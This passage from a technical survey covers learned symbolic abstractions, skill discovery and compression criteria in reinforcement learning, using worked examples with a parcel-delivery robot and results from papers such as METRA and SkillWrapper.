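Sets the agent learned from thousands of examples were not accurate enough for planning. Moving the hand to an object leaves the hand within 0.05 units of it, which is exactly the range in which the agent can use the object. So the test rejects a plan that works if the learned image is slightly too wide or the learned starting set is slightly too narrow.

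### From certain plans to probable ones

Konidaris and colleagues replaced sets with probabilities to solve this problem. One type of symbol now names a distribution over the states the agent may be in. Another gives the probability that a skill can start in each state, which lets the agent express doubt about states it has never visited. If Z₀ is the distribution over starting states, the probability that the agent can run the whole plan is

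∏ⱼ Σₛ Zⱼ₋₁(s) · P(s ∈ I(oⱼ)),

where Zⱼ is the distribution over states after skill j, given that all skills so far could start. (For continuous states, the sum becomes an integral.) The agent can add up each skill's expected reward in the same way.

Suppose the parcel robot is 95% sure that it lacks the parcel, and that *fetch* now gives up if its first grab fails, which happens one time in ten. *Fetch* can start with probability 0.95, and *drop-off* can then start with probability 0.9, so the plan runs to the end with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. This calculation counts the 5% chance that the robot already holds the parcel as failure, even though the robot would then have no need to fetch it.

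*From Skills to Symbols* reports a test in the Treasure Game, a computer game with ladders, doors, a key and a lock. The agent had nine skills, such as climbing a ladder or jumping left. It ran skills at random 4,000 times and built 30 symbols and 345 rules from the results. Using these, a standard planner took 0.18 seconds to find a way to collect the treasure and return home, which takes at least 42 skill executions, or about 3,800 basic moves. Some learned probabilities were very accurate, such as an estimate of 79.5% for a handle that flips 80% of the time. Many of the rules described impossible situations, such as standing inside a concrete block, but they did no harm because the agent could never reach those situations.

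The next experiment used a real two-armed robot, which had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. The robot could not open either container while holding the bottle. A bright light in the cupboard blinded its camera, and the open cupboard door blocked the light switch. After 167 skill executions, the robot had learned 12 rules, and the planner found plans for two tasks in 5 and 4 milliseconds. To move the bottle to the cupboard, the robot opened the cooler, left the bottle there, switched off the light and opened the cupboard before going back for the bottle.

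The learned model still contained mistakes. For example, it assigned a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the light switch, because of an error in compressing one camera image. The robot also had considerable help from the researchers, who programmed its skills, chose which ones it practised, and gave it a simple memory for objects hidden behind closed doors.

### Soundness and completeness

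A symbolic model is sound if its plans have the outcomes it predicts. It is complete if every sequence of skills that would work has a matching abstract plan. The parcel robot's model would be unsound if it predicted that *deliver* works straight after *fetch*, which it doesn't, and incomplete if it ruled out *fetch* followed by *carry*, which does work. The playroom agent's learned sets made its model incomplete.

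Either property is easy to achieve alone. A model with no rules is sound because it makes no predictions that could be wrong, and a model in which every skill can always start and achieve any goal is complete.

Researchers use these terms differently. *From Skills to Symbols* requires a sound model to predict exactly the set of states the agent could be in, so such a model cannot miss feasible plans either.

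### Continuous abstract states

Symbols that are either true or false suit doors and switches better than positions in a maze. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, therefore allow continuous abstract states. Their abstraction φ must satisfy two conditions for every skill o and every reachable state s:

T(s′ | s, o) = T(s′ | φ(s), o), and
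P(o can start | s) = P(o can start | φ(s)).

Simulating skills in the abstract model provably gives the same distribution over real trajectories as running them if and only if φ meets these conditions. When there are finitely many abstract states, the conditions amount to requiring that each skill's outcome not depend on where it started, if a skill started in different abstract states is counted as different skills.

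For a robot with *fetch* and *drop-off*, φ can leave out the room but has to keep the lamp, because it must contain enough to predict the complete next state. *Fetch* ends in the store from either room, so the starting room doesn't matter, but it leaves the lamp as it was, so the lamp's next state depends on its current one. The lamp-blind abstraction is almost the reverse, since it keeps the room and drops the lamp. The extra detail in φ lets the agent reuse its model for goals it did not know about during learning, including goals that involve the lamp.

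The abstract model's values are correct only on average over the real states that an abstract state may represent. If the robot is equally likely to start in either room, the abstract value of fetching and delivering the parcel is about 0.77, while the true values are 0.81 from the store and 0.729 from the dock.

When φ is inexact, the error in any action value is at most

(√ε_R + γ V_max √ε_T) / (1 − γ),

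where ε_R and ε_T bound the squared errors in rewards and transitions, and V_max is the largest possible value. For the parcel robot, with exact rewards and a total error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities, the bound is 0.09. The theorem requires the error to be small in every relevant state. The training method maximises the information that φ keeps about the next state and about which skills can start, which controls only the average error over the training data.

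In experiments with a simulated ball and a four-legged robot in a maze, the learned abstractions kept mainly position and dropped most other details, such as the ball's velocity and the robot's joint angles. In the maze, an agent planning with the abstract model learned faster than DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, two general-purpose agents that also learn world models. The agent was again given its skills, each of which moved the ball or the robot a fixed distance in one direction.

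### Predicates from a foundation model

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can interpret both text and images, to invent the symbols. The robot starts with skills but no predicates. It tries sequences of skills, records camera images before and after each skill, and observes whether the skill succeeded.

SkillWrapper prompts the foundation model for a new predicate only when the current ones cannot explain what happened. It does this when one attempt at a skill succeeds and another fails, but the current model predicted that both would succeed. If the parcel robot's *drop-off* worked once and failed once, the foundation model would receive both cases and might propose "the robot is holding the parcel". SkillWrapper also prompts for a predicate when a success and a failure appear to have the same effects. It keeps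 a proposed predicate only if it helps explain the whole record of attempts.

Yang and colleagues prove three results of decreasing strength:

- If the learned model predicts exactly where each skill succeeds and which states count as success, it is sound and complete. Soundness here covers only plans in which no step has two applicable rules with different predictions.
- Once SkillWrapper has resolved all conflicting pairs, the model agrees with every attempt in the data. This says nothing about new situations.
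- As data accumulates, the average error on the kinds of attempts the robot makes while exploring tends to zero. In the simplest case, the probability that this error exceeds ε after K episodes is at most N·e^(−Kε), where N is the number of candidate models.

With a million candidates, the third result needs 337 episodes to ensure an error below 5% with 95% confidence. It also assumes that skills are deterministic and that the foundation model always judges correctly whether a predicate is true.

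Yang and colleagues tested the system on 50 problems in a simulated kitchen, using GPT-5 as the foundation model. Ten of the problems were impossible, and the right response to those was to return no plan.

| Method | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
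| Foundation model chooses each action | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| Foundation model invents predicates without the triggers | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |

Impossible problems alone are a poor test of soundness because a model that can plan almost nothing also rejects every one of them, as the last row shows. SkillWrapper's perfect score on them is stronger evidence because SkillWrapper also solved many of the possible problems.

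Results on a real robot arm were less clear. SkillWrapper solved 77% of problems in the environments where it had trained, but recognised only 67% of the impossible ones. The expert's rules did worse on both, at 67% and 47%. There were only five problems of each kind and three runs, so these differences are uncertain.

### Checking each plan instead of the whole model

An agent with unreliable symbols can also check every plan before acting. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and offers no soundness theorem. Its simulated arm learns from 160,000 random interactions with blocks. One neural network predicts the effects of actions through a layer whose outputs are pushed towards zero or one, and these outputs become the symbols. A second network predicts the blocks' continuous positions more accurately.

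The rules built from the symbols have several possible outcomes. The planner samples 100 versions of the rules, each with one outcome per rule, and looks for a plan in each version. The second network then simulates the candidate plans, starting with the one that came up most often. The system accepts a plan if the predicted result lies within 7 cm of the goal. If no candidate passes, the system searches directly over continuous positions, which is slower.

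Of the symbolic plans that passed the check, 94.2% succeeded, and 90.9% of those that failed it would have failed. The system solved about 60% of problems with symbols alone, taking 0.006 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 seconds for continuous search on the same problems. Its overall success rate did not differ significantly from that of continuous search.

The check therefore catches most of the false predictions, and the fallback search recovers some of the missed plans. But both networks learn from the same random interactions. Dogangun and colleagues acknowledge that this data covers rare but critical events poorly, so the check may miss the same events the symbols do. Success also fell as tasks got longer, from 82% for problems made with two actions to 60% for those made with five. Observing the result and replanning raised the 60% to 72%.

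### Abstractions written by a language model

In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave GPT-4o a detailed planning problem in formal notation, rather than a robot's experience, and asked it to write a simpler version for a stated purpose. The simpler version might merge "book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" into "book accommodation", or turn entering a username and then a password into "log in".

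Their formal definition of soundness maps each abstract action to a detailed program that carries it out, and each abstract fact to a detailed condition. The two levels must match at every step in which facts hold and which actions are possible. If a sound abstraction implies that a sequence of actions achieves something, some detailed version of that sequence achieves it too.

Banihashemi and colleagues checked GPT-4o's abstractions with a planner, a plan validator and human experts, but did not ask it for the mapping or verify that the abstractions meet this definition. A validator can confirm that a plan follows the rules of the abstract problem, but soundness depends on whether those rules also hold in the detailed problem. GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop irrelevant details such as a room's view. It made more when it had to merge alternative actions, and still more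 when it had to merge sequences of actions. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but a guarantee would still require the mapping and a proof.

### Are the symbols only as good as the skills?

The guarantees above for robots cover only plans built from the agent's existing skills. A model can be sound and complete in this sense and still leave out things the agent could physically do. For example, with only *fetch* and *drop-off*, the parcel robot cannot plan to go to the dock without the parcel, although a single *move* would take it there from the store.

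The skills also determine what the symbols mean. *From Skills to Symbols* gives the example of a robot in a room. If its skills drive it to the middle of each wall, it needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If they follow a wall until they reach a corner or a door, it needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner". An accurate symbolic model lets the agent predict how often a plan will work, but it doesn't make the skills more reliable. If each skill in a 42-step plan works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan works only about 12% of the time.

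Konidaris's skill-symbol loop is a partial reply. The agent keeps adding levels of new skills and symbols on top of its first ones. To solve a task, it starts at the most abstract level and moves down until it finds one that can express the task and contains a plan. A level can express a task if its abstract states cover every possible starting state and at least one set of them lies entirely within the goal. Because the original problem remains at the bottom level, a poor choice of skills slows the agent down but does not put any task out of reach.

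Konidaris illustrates this with a taxi that carries a passenger around a 5 × 5 grid with four depots. The basic problem has 650 states. Skills for driving to each depot reduce that number to 20, and skills for taking the passenger to each depot reduce it to 4. The table gives planning times in milliseconds for three tasks.

| Task | Level used | Full hierarchy | Skills added, states unchanged | Basic moves only |
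|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the passenger to a depot | 4 states | under 1 | 770 | 1,423 |
| Get the taxi to a particular depot | 20 states | 11 | 1,011 | 1,767 |
| Leave the passenger away from any depot | 650 states | 1,343 | 1,174 | 1,315 |

For the first two tasks, most of the speedup came from the smaller set of states, since adding skills alone saved less than half the time. For the third, planning with the hierarchy was slightly slower than planning with basic moves, because the agent first had to rule out the two upper levels.

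The loop automates the choice of symbols but not the choice of skills. Konidaris designed the taxi's skills by hand for trips between depots, and those are the trips they speed up. An agent working alone would need a method for discovering skills, and any such method can be used in the loop. Konidaris warns that more levels are not necessarily better, because each one adds search time and so must shrink the problem sharply and be likely to solve the tasks the agent will face.

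## What makes a discovered skill worth having?

The guarantees in the previous section took the agent's skills as given. An agent that invents its own skills has to decide which ones to keep, usually before it knows what tasks it will face. Some proposed measures score a set of skills by how varied it is, and others by how much it speeds up planning or exploration.

### Diversity as mutual information

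Most methods for discovering skills without a reward give the agent a random label z at the start of each episode and train one policy, π(a | s, z), that can react to the label. Each value of z then counts as a skill. The usual training objective, as *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) describes it, is the mutual information between the skill and some aspect of the resulting behaviour, such as the states S that the agent reaches:

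I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = E[log p(z | s)] − E[log p(z)].

This is high if an observer who sees only the state can tell which skill the agent was running. The true probabilities p(z | s) are unknown, so the agent trains a discriminator, a network q(z | s) that guesses the label from the state. The average of log p(z | s) exceeds the average of log q(z | s) by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is never negative. Therefore

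I(S; Z) ≥ E[log q(z | s)] − E[log p(z)],

and the agent can raise the right-hand side by training its policy with the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z). DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"), a widely used method, works in this way.

Suppose the parcel robot starts in the store without the parcel and has two equally likely labels. Under one label it keeps its arm still, and under the other it raises the arm by one degree. If the arm's angle can be determined from the final state, the discriminator always predicts the label correctly, so each skill scores log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. No pair of skills can score higher, because the label has only 1 bit of entropy.

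If we replace the arm movement with *fetch*, which fails one time in ten, and the other skill is standing still, the mutual information drops to about 0.76 bits. This is because, when the robot ends up without the parcel, the discriminator can't determine with certainty whether it stood still or failed to grab the parcel. The objective therefore scores the useful skill lower than the arm movement.

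*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that neural networks easily detect tiny numerical differences, so skills trained against a discriminator often differ only slightly. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the states, so raising the arm by ninety degrees earns the same 1 bit as a tiny movement.

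### Why the agent stays near home

Training makes this worse, because the discriminator learns only from states the agent has visited. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) shows that with N discrete skills and perfect estimates, the agent can earn a reward of up to log N in a known state but gets 0 in a state it has never seen. In a maze with narrow passages, the existing methods tested mostly divided up the first room and hardly went beyond the states that an untrained, random policy reached.

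Campos and colleagues keep the objective and change how the agent optimises it. Their method first fixes a distribution over the states that the skills should cover, ideally a uniform one. It then trains a model that assigns labels to regions of that distribution, and finally trains a policy to reach the region for each label. This gave much better coverage of the maze, but the states have to come from an oracle that knows which ones are valid or from a separate exploration policy. The method therefore relies on something else to explore, which was the hard part of the original problem.

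### Which policies can mutual information find?

Even perfect optimisation leaves out most of the behaviours an agent might need. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, represent each policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each state:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

The achievable distributions form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and corners. If rewards depend only on the state, a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its ρ(s) values. Some corner always maximizes this sum, and every corner is the best choice for some reward function. A complete set of skills would therefore include one for each corner.

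The mutual information between skills and states equals the average KL divergence between each skill's state distribution and the average distribution over all skills. Maximising it puts all the probability on skills whose distributions are as far from that average as possible. These are always at corners of the set of achievable state distributions, so each skill is optimal for some reward function. This is only weak evidence that a skill is worth having, since a reward function can be written even for holding an arm at one degree.

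Maximizing mutual information can miss most of the polytope's corners. The skills it chooses must all be equally far from their average distribution. With n states, that average has n − 1 free numbers, and the shared distance adds one more. Each skill imposes one condition, so n skills fix all n numbers, and another skill would fit only by coincidence. The polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With eight states and three actions, that is up to 6,561 corners, but mutual information yields at most eight distinct skills, and giving the agent more labels only produces duplicates.

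Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a result that supports the method. Suppose an agent starts from some state distribution, then learns of a reward function and adapts. Its penalty is the reward it still falls short of, plus the KL divergence between its new distribution and the starting one. Starting from the average state distribution of the mutual-information skills minimises the worst-case penalty. The skills may therefore be more useful as a starting point for learning than as a fixed set to choose from. But the proof assumes that the agent can adjust its state distribution directly, whereas a real agent can only change it by adjusting its policy, and has to discover which states the new policy reaches.

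### Rewarding distance

Another fix is to reward skills for taking the agent to states that are far apart. An earlier method, LSD, measured this with ordinary Euclidean distance. In a simulated task with a robot arm and an object, this led the arm to wave its gripper around and ignore the object, because moving the gripper covers distance more easily than moving the object.

Park, Lee and colleagues instead use a distance that depends on what the agent can already control. They train a model q(s′ | s) of the transitions that the current skills produce, and use −log q(s′ | s) as the length of a step. Rare transitions therefore count as longer than common ones, so the agent keeps moving on to changes it hasn't mastered. Their agent learned to push the object around without any reward for doing so. A parcel robot trained this way would have a reason to move on from driving to grabbing. A lamp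 flickering at random would also produce rare transitions, but these would add no reward on average because the flickering doesn't depend on the skill label.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measure distance by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. This works for camera images, where Euclidean distance between pixels means little. They replace the KL divergence in the definition of mutual information with the Wasserstein distance and simplify the result in four steps:

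1. By a standard duality theorem, the new objective equals the best result achievable by a score function f(s, z) that is high for states and labels that occur together and low for shuffled pairs. The score may not change faster than the distance does.
2. They set f(s, z) = φ(s)·z, where φ maps states to a small latent space and z is a direction in that space. They look only at the final state. If the directions average to zero, the shuffled pairs contribute nothing.
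3. The final score splits into one reward per step, (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.
4. With distance measured in steps, the limit on f becomes a simple rule that φ may place neighbouring states at most 1 apart.

The agent therefore earns reward by travelling as far as it can in the direction given by its label. In a long corridor with labels +1 and −1, an agent that takes one step in either direction earns at most 1 per episode, while one that walks ten steps can earn 10. The mutual information would be 1 bit for both agents.

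Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, generally using eight training runs. The agent received direct state readings in two environments (an ant and a running cheetah) and only 64 × 64 images in the other three (a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a kitchen). METRA was the only method that learned to move the four-legged robot and the humanoid around from images. Without further training, it also performed best on all five goal-reaching tasks by choosing the direction from φ(s) to φ(goal). Methods that simply sought new states struggled even with the ant, whose 29 state variables allow endless new leg positions.

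In the movement tasks, coverage measured how much ground the robot covered, which a distance measured in steps also tends to favour. A method that taught the ant twenty useful things to do with its legs while standing still would have scored badly. METRA's latent space is small, so it prioritises whatever takes longest to traverse. In a large warehouse, that would be the floor, and a one-step change such as grabbing a parcel might get no skill. METRA also limits the distance between two states to the shorter of the two journeys between them. Knocking a vase off a table takes one step, so the fallen vase counts as one step away, however long it would take to put it back.

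### Can mutual information still be enough?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that METRA's success does not require abandoning mutual information. METRA's training uses a single multiplier to enforce the rule about neighbouring states, so the rule holds only on average. In a long run with the ant, the average squared distance between neighbours was 0.9884, but individual distances varied widely. With the rule relaxed in this way, METRA's objective for φ closely approximates

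E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z] − E[ log E_z′ exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′) ],

where z′ is a randomly drawn label. This is a known lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. When the researchers trained φ on this bound directly, METRA performed just as well.

However, the policy uses only the first term as its reward. Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method, CSF, on the same principle. Over ten runs on each of six tasks, it roughly matched METRA at exploring, reaching goals and learning later tasks. When they put the second term back into the policy's reward, so that the agent maximised plain mutual information, CSF failed to discover skills. Three other ways of scoring states against labels also failed badly.

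Mutual information is enough to learn a good representation, but the policy needs a different reward. A set of skills' mutual information score doesn't show whether the skills are just twitches.

### Differences that people care about

Rho and colleagues keep the distance-based approach but use a language model to determine how different two states are. A fixed rule turns each state into a sentence, the language model describes it according to a user's prompt, and the distance between two states is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their descriptions' embeddings. If the prompt covers only the gap between the arm and an object, other arm movements don't change the description and so earn no reward. In one demonstration, the robot learned to move only the edible objects on a table. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses feedback from people for a similar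 purpose. Both approaches rule out the one-degree twitch, but they no longer leave the choice of skills to the agent.

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded behaviour instead. Its method cuts unlabelled recordings into skills and uses a grammar to combine these into higher-level ones, much as words combine into phrases. The paper scores the result on how well it divides the recordings, how often skills recur and how good the hierarchy is. On Minecraft and the similar game Craftax, the method consistently beat existing ones, and its hierarchies sped up later learning. These games are much closer to open-ended problems than a walking ant is, but the agent needs recordings of behaviour worth copying.

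Language-model agents still rarely discover skills without human help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such agents, finds that most systems advertised as learning autonomously rely on people to provide a curriculum, demonstrations or explicit rewards.

### Skills that shorten planning

A more direct approach is to measure what the skills save. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, consider an agent that plans by value iteration, which starts from a guess for every state's value and repeatedly applies the equation for V* until the values settle. Let L(O) be the number of passes needed for all values to come within ε of the truth when the agent has a set of options O in addition to its basic actions. There are two versions of the problem:

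- Find the smallest set O such that L(O) ≤ ℓ.
- Find the set of at most k options with the smallest L(O).

The analysis uses point options, which start in one particular state and end in another. Without a restriction like this, the answer would be trivial, because the best single option would be the optimal policy itself.

If the parcel robot ignores the lamp and starts with all values at zero, value iteration takes four passes, one for each step back from the delivery. An option that runs from "store, parcel not held" to delivery reduces this to two passes. A point-option version of *fetch*, from "dock, parcel not held" to "store, parcel held", reduces it only to three.

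Both versions are NP-hard, even when actions are deterministic. The proof encodes set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. Each set becomes a state two steps from the goal, and each element becomes a state with arrows to the states of the sets that contain it. An option from a set's state to the goal lets all the set's elements settle within two passes, so choosing the fewest options means choosing the fewest sets.

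For problems where each action has only one possible outcome, Jinnai and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that uses at most about log n times as many options as necessary, where n is the size of the input. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP. But running the algorithm takes more computation than solving the original problem, so it is useful mainly to researchers, who can compare faster methods against it on small problems.

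### Skills that shorten exploration

The planning criterion requires a known goal. *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (Jinnai, Park and colleagues, 2019) deals with an agent that has not yet found any reward. The paper models the agent as wandering at random over a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are possible moves. The cover time is the expected number of steps the agent needs to visit every state from the worst starting state. The expected time to find a reward is therefore at most the cover time, wherever the reward is.

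Minimising the cover time directly is very difficult, so they minimise an upper bound instead. For a graph with n states, the cover time is at most about

n² ln n / λ₂,

where λ₂ is the graph's algebraic connectivity. To calculate it, let A be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbouring states and D the diagonal matrix of each state's number of neighbours. Then λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2). It is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces, small if a few narrow passages hold it together, and larger if there are many routes between its parts.

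The eigenvector that belongs to λ₂ gives each state a position on a line, with neighbours tending to be close together. The algorithm finds the states at the two ends, adds an option in each direction between them, and repeats. Take four rooms in a row. Here λ₂ is 0.5 and the cover time is 11 steps. Connecting the end rooms turns the row into a ring, which raises λ₂ to 1 and lowers the cover time to 6. The bound falls from about 44 to 22, so it is loose but moves in the right direction. (The calculation counts an option as a single step, however many moves it takes.)

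In a standard grid world with four rooms, eight such options raised λ₂ from 0.023 to 0.065 and cut the cover time from 1,094.8 to 672.0. Eigenoptions, a related method based on several eigenvectors of the original graph, cut it to 695.9. Raising λ₂ does not always shorten the cover time, because adding a connection can make a random walk slower.

The method also needs a graph in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The parcel robot's graph fails this requirement because the lamp never changes, which splits the eight states into two separate pieces. λ₂ is therefore zero, and no skill can join the pieces. The robot would have to drop the lamp from its state description for this measure to apply to its skills. Large problems are less of an obstacle, since *Multi-agent Deep Covering Skill Discovery* (2022) explains how an agent can estimate the eigenvector from sampled transitions.

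### Sensible skills that slow learning down

Doorways seem like obvious subgoals for a robot that moves between rooms. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, tested them in a four-room grid with 104 states. The agent started in the upper-left room and used Q-learning to learn to reach a goal in the lower-right one. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

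An agent that had four perfect options from the start, one for reaching each doorway, learned more slowly than an agent with no options. Until it first finds the goal, the agent with options chooses at random among four single steps and the four options. Every option takes it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal, so to get from there to the goal it must choose at least five single steps in a row. The chance of choosing five in a row is only 1 in 32, and the steps also have to go in the right direction.

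The same options helped when the agent received them after 20 episodes, or when it could not use them in the room with the goal. But the gains reported for discovered options may come from experience replay, in which agents update their estimates again from stored experience. Agents usually learn an option's policy this way, and in Jong and colleagues' test, replay without options brought the same improvement as replay with them.

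Options also did not help an agent that started with high estimates for all actions, a common way to ensure thorough exploration. Such an agent must try every alternative before settling on the best one. It learned no faster even with an additional option that led straight to the goal.

Options were most clearly useful when they replaced basic actions. An agent that could use only options outside the goal's room, and only basic moves inside it, learned very quickly because it had far fewer situations to explore. But designing that restriction required knowing where the goal was. An agent would ordinarily have to explore all the rooms to find it, which would use up the time the restriction saved.

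These results are consistent with the work on cover time, because doorway options keep pulling a random walk back to the middle of the grid, whereas covering options connect its far ends. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues also warn that options that help with learning may not help with planning, and vice versa, so a skill that does well on one needs a separate test on the other.

### Does a skill mean the same thing everywhere?

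A planner that uses discovered skills also has to know what each label will do. A learned skill label can behave like the earlier robot's numbered buttons, whose effects swapped depending on the lamp. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of labeling skills for a simulated arm that rearranges six blocks. The skills came from 120,000 demonstrations already divided into complete movements, so the experiment tests how to label skills rather than how to discover them.

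The simplest of the four names for a skill was a compressed version of the random input from which the policy generates a movement. The second was a learned code that describes how the scene changes relative to the starting state, so the same code rarely produces the same skill from a different state. The third, an object-centric code, specifies which object moves and where it goes, so it means the same thing in every state. The fourth was a hand-written label such as "stack this block on that one". With each kind of name, a world model predicted the result of a whole skill, and a planner searched for a sequence of skills that led to the goal.

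| Name for the skill | Policy carries it out | World model ranks the true effect first | One-skill tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed random input | 30% (any valid skill) | not measured | 8% |
| State-dependent code | 90% | 60% | 79% |
| Object-centric code | 92% | 59% | 92% |
| Hand-written label | 95–98% | 98% | at least 93% |

Planning with individual motor commands solved 1% of one-skill tasks, so even the state-dependent code was a large improvement. But the state-dependent code's success rate fell to 5% on tasks that needed six skills, while hand-written labels still solved at least 93%. On tasks that needed two to five skills, the object-centric code succeeded between half and three quarters as often as the hand-written labels.

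A stable meaning therefore seems to help an agent combine skills, but it does not by itself make their effects easier to predict. The world model did no better with object-centric codes than with state-dependent ones, although with the state-dependent codes it also received a prediction of the resulting scene. The object-centric code also builds in some human knowledge because it assumes that there is a list of identifiable objects and that each skill moves exactly one of them.

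Much of the hand-written labels' advantage came from rules about when each skill can start. When Matoses Gimenez and colleagues removed the rules about which skills apply and what they change, success with those labels fell by 10 to 47 percentage points. Removing the learned equivalent from the object-centric code lowered its success by 2 to 13 points. Without this knowledge, the labels and the code performed almost equally well.

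## How much can be thrown away?

Most of the tests so far penalise an abstraction for losing something the agent needs, but not for keeping too much. The identity abstraction, which keeps everything, passes any test of sufficiency. A compression criterion addresses this by ranking the smaller of two abstractions higher when both work equally well. Applying it means choosing a measure of size and deciding how much performance to give up for a smaller description.

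### Three measures of size

One measure is the number of abstract states. Another is the number of bits the abstract state reveals about the ground state, I(S; φ(S)). If the abstraction puts each state in exactly one group, this equals the entropy of the groups. A third measure is the length of the program that computes φ. For the parcel robot, with all eight states equally likely, the candidates compare as follows.

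| Abstraction | Abstract states | Bits | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8 | 3 | copy all three readings |
| Lamp-blind | 4 | 2 | copy the room and the parcel |
| Best-action | 3 | 1.5 | check whether the room and parcel call for *grab*, *deliver* or neither |
| Single-state | 1 | 0 | output a constant |

The best-action groups have probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, which gives ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. This abstraction has fewer states and takes fewer bits than the lamp-blind one, but it needs a longer program.

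Program length also separates abstractions that score the same on the other two measures. There are 105 ways to split eight states into four pairs, and all of them carry 2 bits. Only three of them drop a single variable (the lamp, the room or the parcel). Most of the others need a list of which state belongs to which pair, and in a real warehouse that list would be very long.

The bit count depends on how often each state occurs. A robot that starts in the store and acts optimally spends a third of its steps in each of three situations and never visits the dock without the parcel. The lamp-blind and best-action abstractions then both carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, although only the lamp-blind one is safe to plan with.

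### Describing behaviour briefly

The minimum description length principle combines program length with fit to data. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) applies it to skills and writes the description length of a dataset D as

L(D) = L(D | θ) + L(θ),

where L(θ) is the length of the model and L(D | θ) is the length of the data once the model is known.

Suppose the robot's log repeats the sequence *grab*, *move*, *deliver*. With three possible actions, each entry takes about 1.58 bits, so one delivery takes 4.75. Defining the sequence as a skill takes 4.75 bits once and adds a fourth symbol, so each use of the skill takes 2 bits. The skill lengthens the log of a single delivery from 4.75 bits to 6.75, but shortens the log of a hundred deliveries from about 475 bits to 205.

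*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) tests whether compressibility predicts how much skills help. It scores environments by how poorly their solutions compress, then compares how many samples an agent needs with and without learned skills. In a cliff-walking task that scored 0, the agent with skills needed a few millionths as many samples. In a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's cube, which scored 0.81, it needed 73% as many. The other two environments fell between these two on both measures, in the same order, but four environments are not many.

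The length of a neural network is hard to define, so *Learning Options via Compression* does not minimise L(θ) directly and instead relies on deep learning's tendency to find simple solutions. Skills written as text avoid this problem because one can count their words. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) uses description length as a training signal for successful episodes, while *SkillZip* (2026) shortens written skills without running them. *SkillZip* is not allowed to delete a rule just because it appears once. For a warehouse robot, "stay out of the dock while a lorry is reversing" might be such a rule.

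### Paying for accuracy in bits

Rate-distortion theory studies how much detail a description must keep if it may contain some errors. Let X be the original state, Z its compressed description, and d(x, z) the distortion, a number for how bad it is to replace x with z. The rate-distortion function

R(D) = min I(X; Z), subject to an average distortion of at most D,

gives the smallest number of bits that keeps the average distortion within D.

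Suppose the distortion is 1 if the description leads the robot to a wrong action and 0 otherwise. To always act correctly, the robot needs at least 1.5 bits. If it may be wrong one time in ten, the minimum falls to about 0.93 bits, and if it may be wrong half the time, it needs no information because it can always choose *move*. Reaching the minimum between these two extremes requires a random abstraction, which sometimes puts a state in the wrong group.

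One finds such descriptions by minimising I(X; Z) + β × (average distortion), where the weight β sets how heavily errors count. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm alternates between assigning each x to z with probability proportional to p(z)·e^(−βd(x, z)) and recomputing p(z), which is how common each z is. It converges to the best solution for the chosen β.

Someone still has to supply d. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, replaced it with a second variable Y that the description should help predict. The objective is then to minimise

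I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y).

The distortion is the KL divergence between the predictions of Y from x and from z, so it follows from the statistics of X and Y. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls the two terms complexity and relevance. The corresponding algorithm is guaranteed to find only a local optimum, which small changes cannot improve but which may not be the best solution overall.

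If Y is the robot's best action, the identity, lamp-blind and best-action abstractions all keep the full 1.5 bits about Y. The best-action abstraction keeps the least information about the state of these three, so it scores best of the four candidates when β is above 1. When β is below 1, the single-state abstraction scores best. The lamp-blind abstraction therefore never scores best under the bottleneck here, even though it is safer to plan with than the best-action abstraction.

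### Compressing an expert's behaviour

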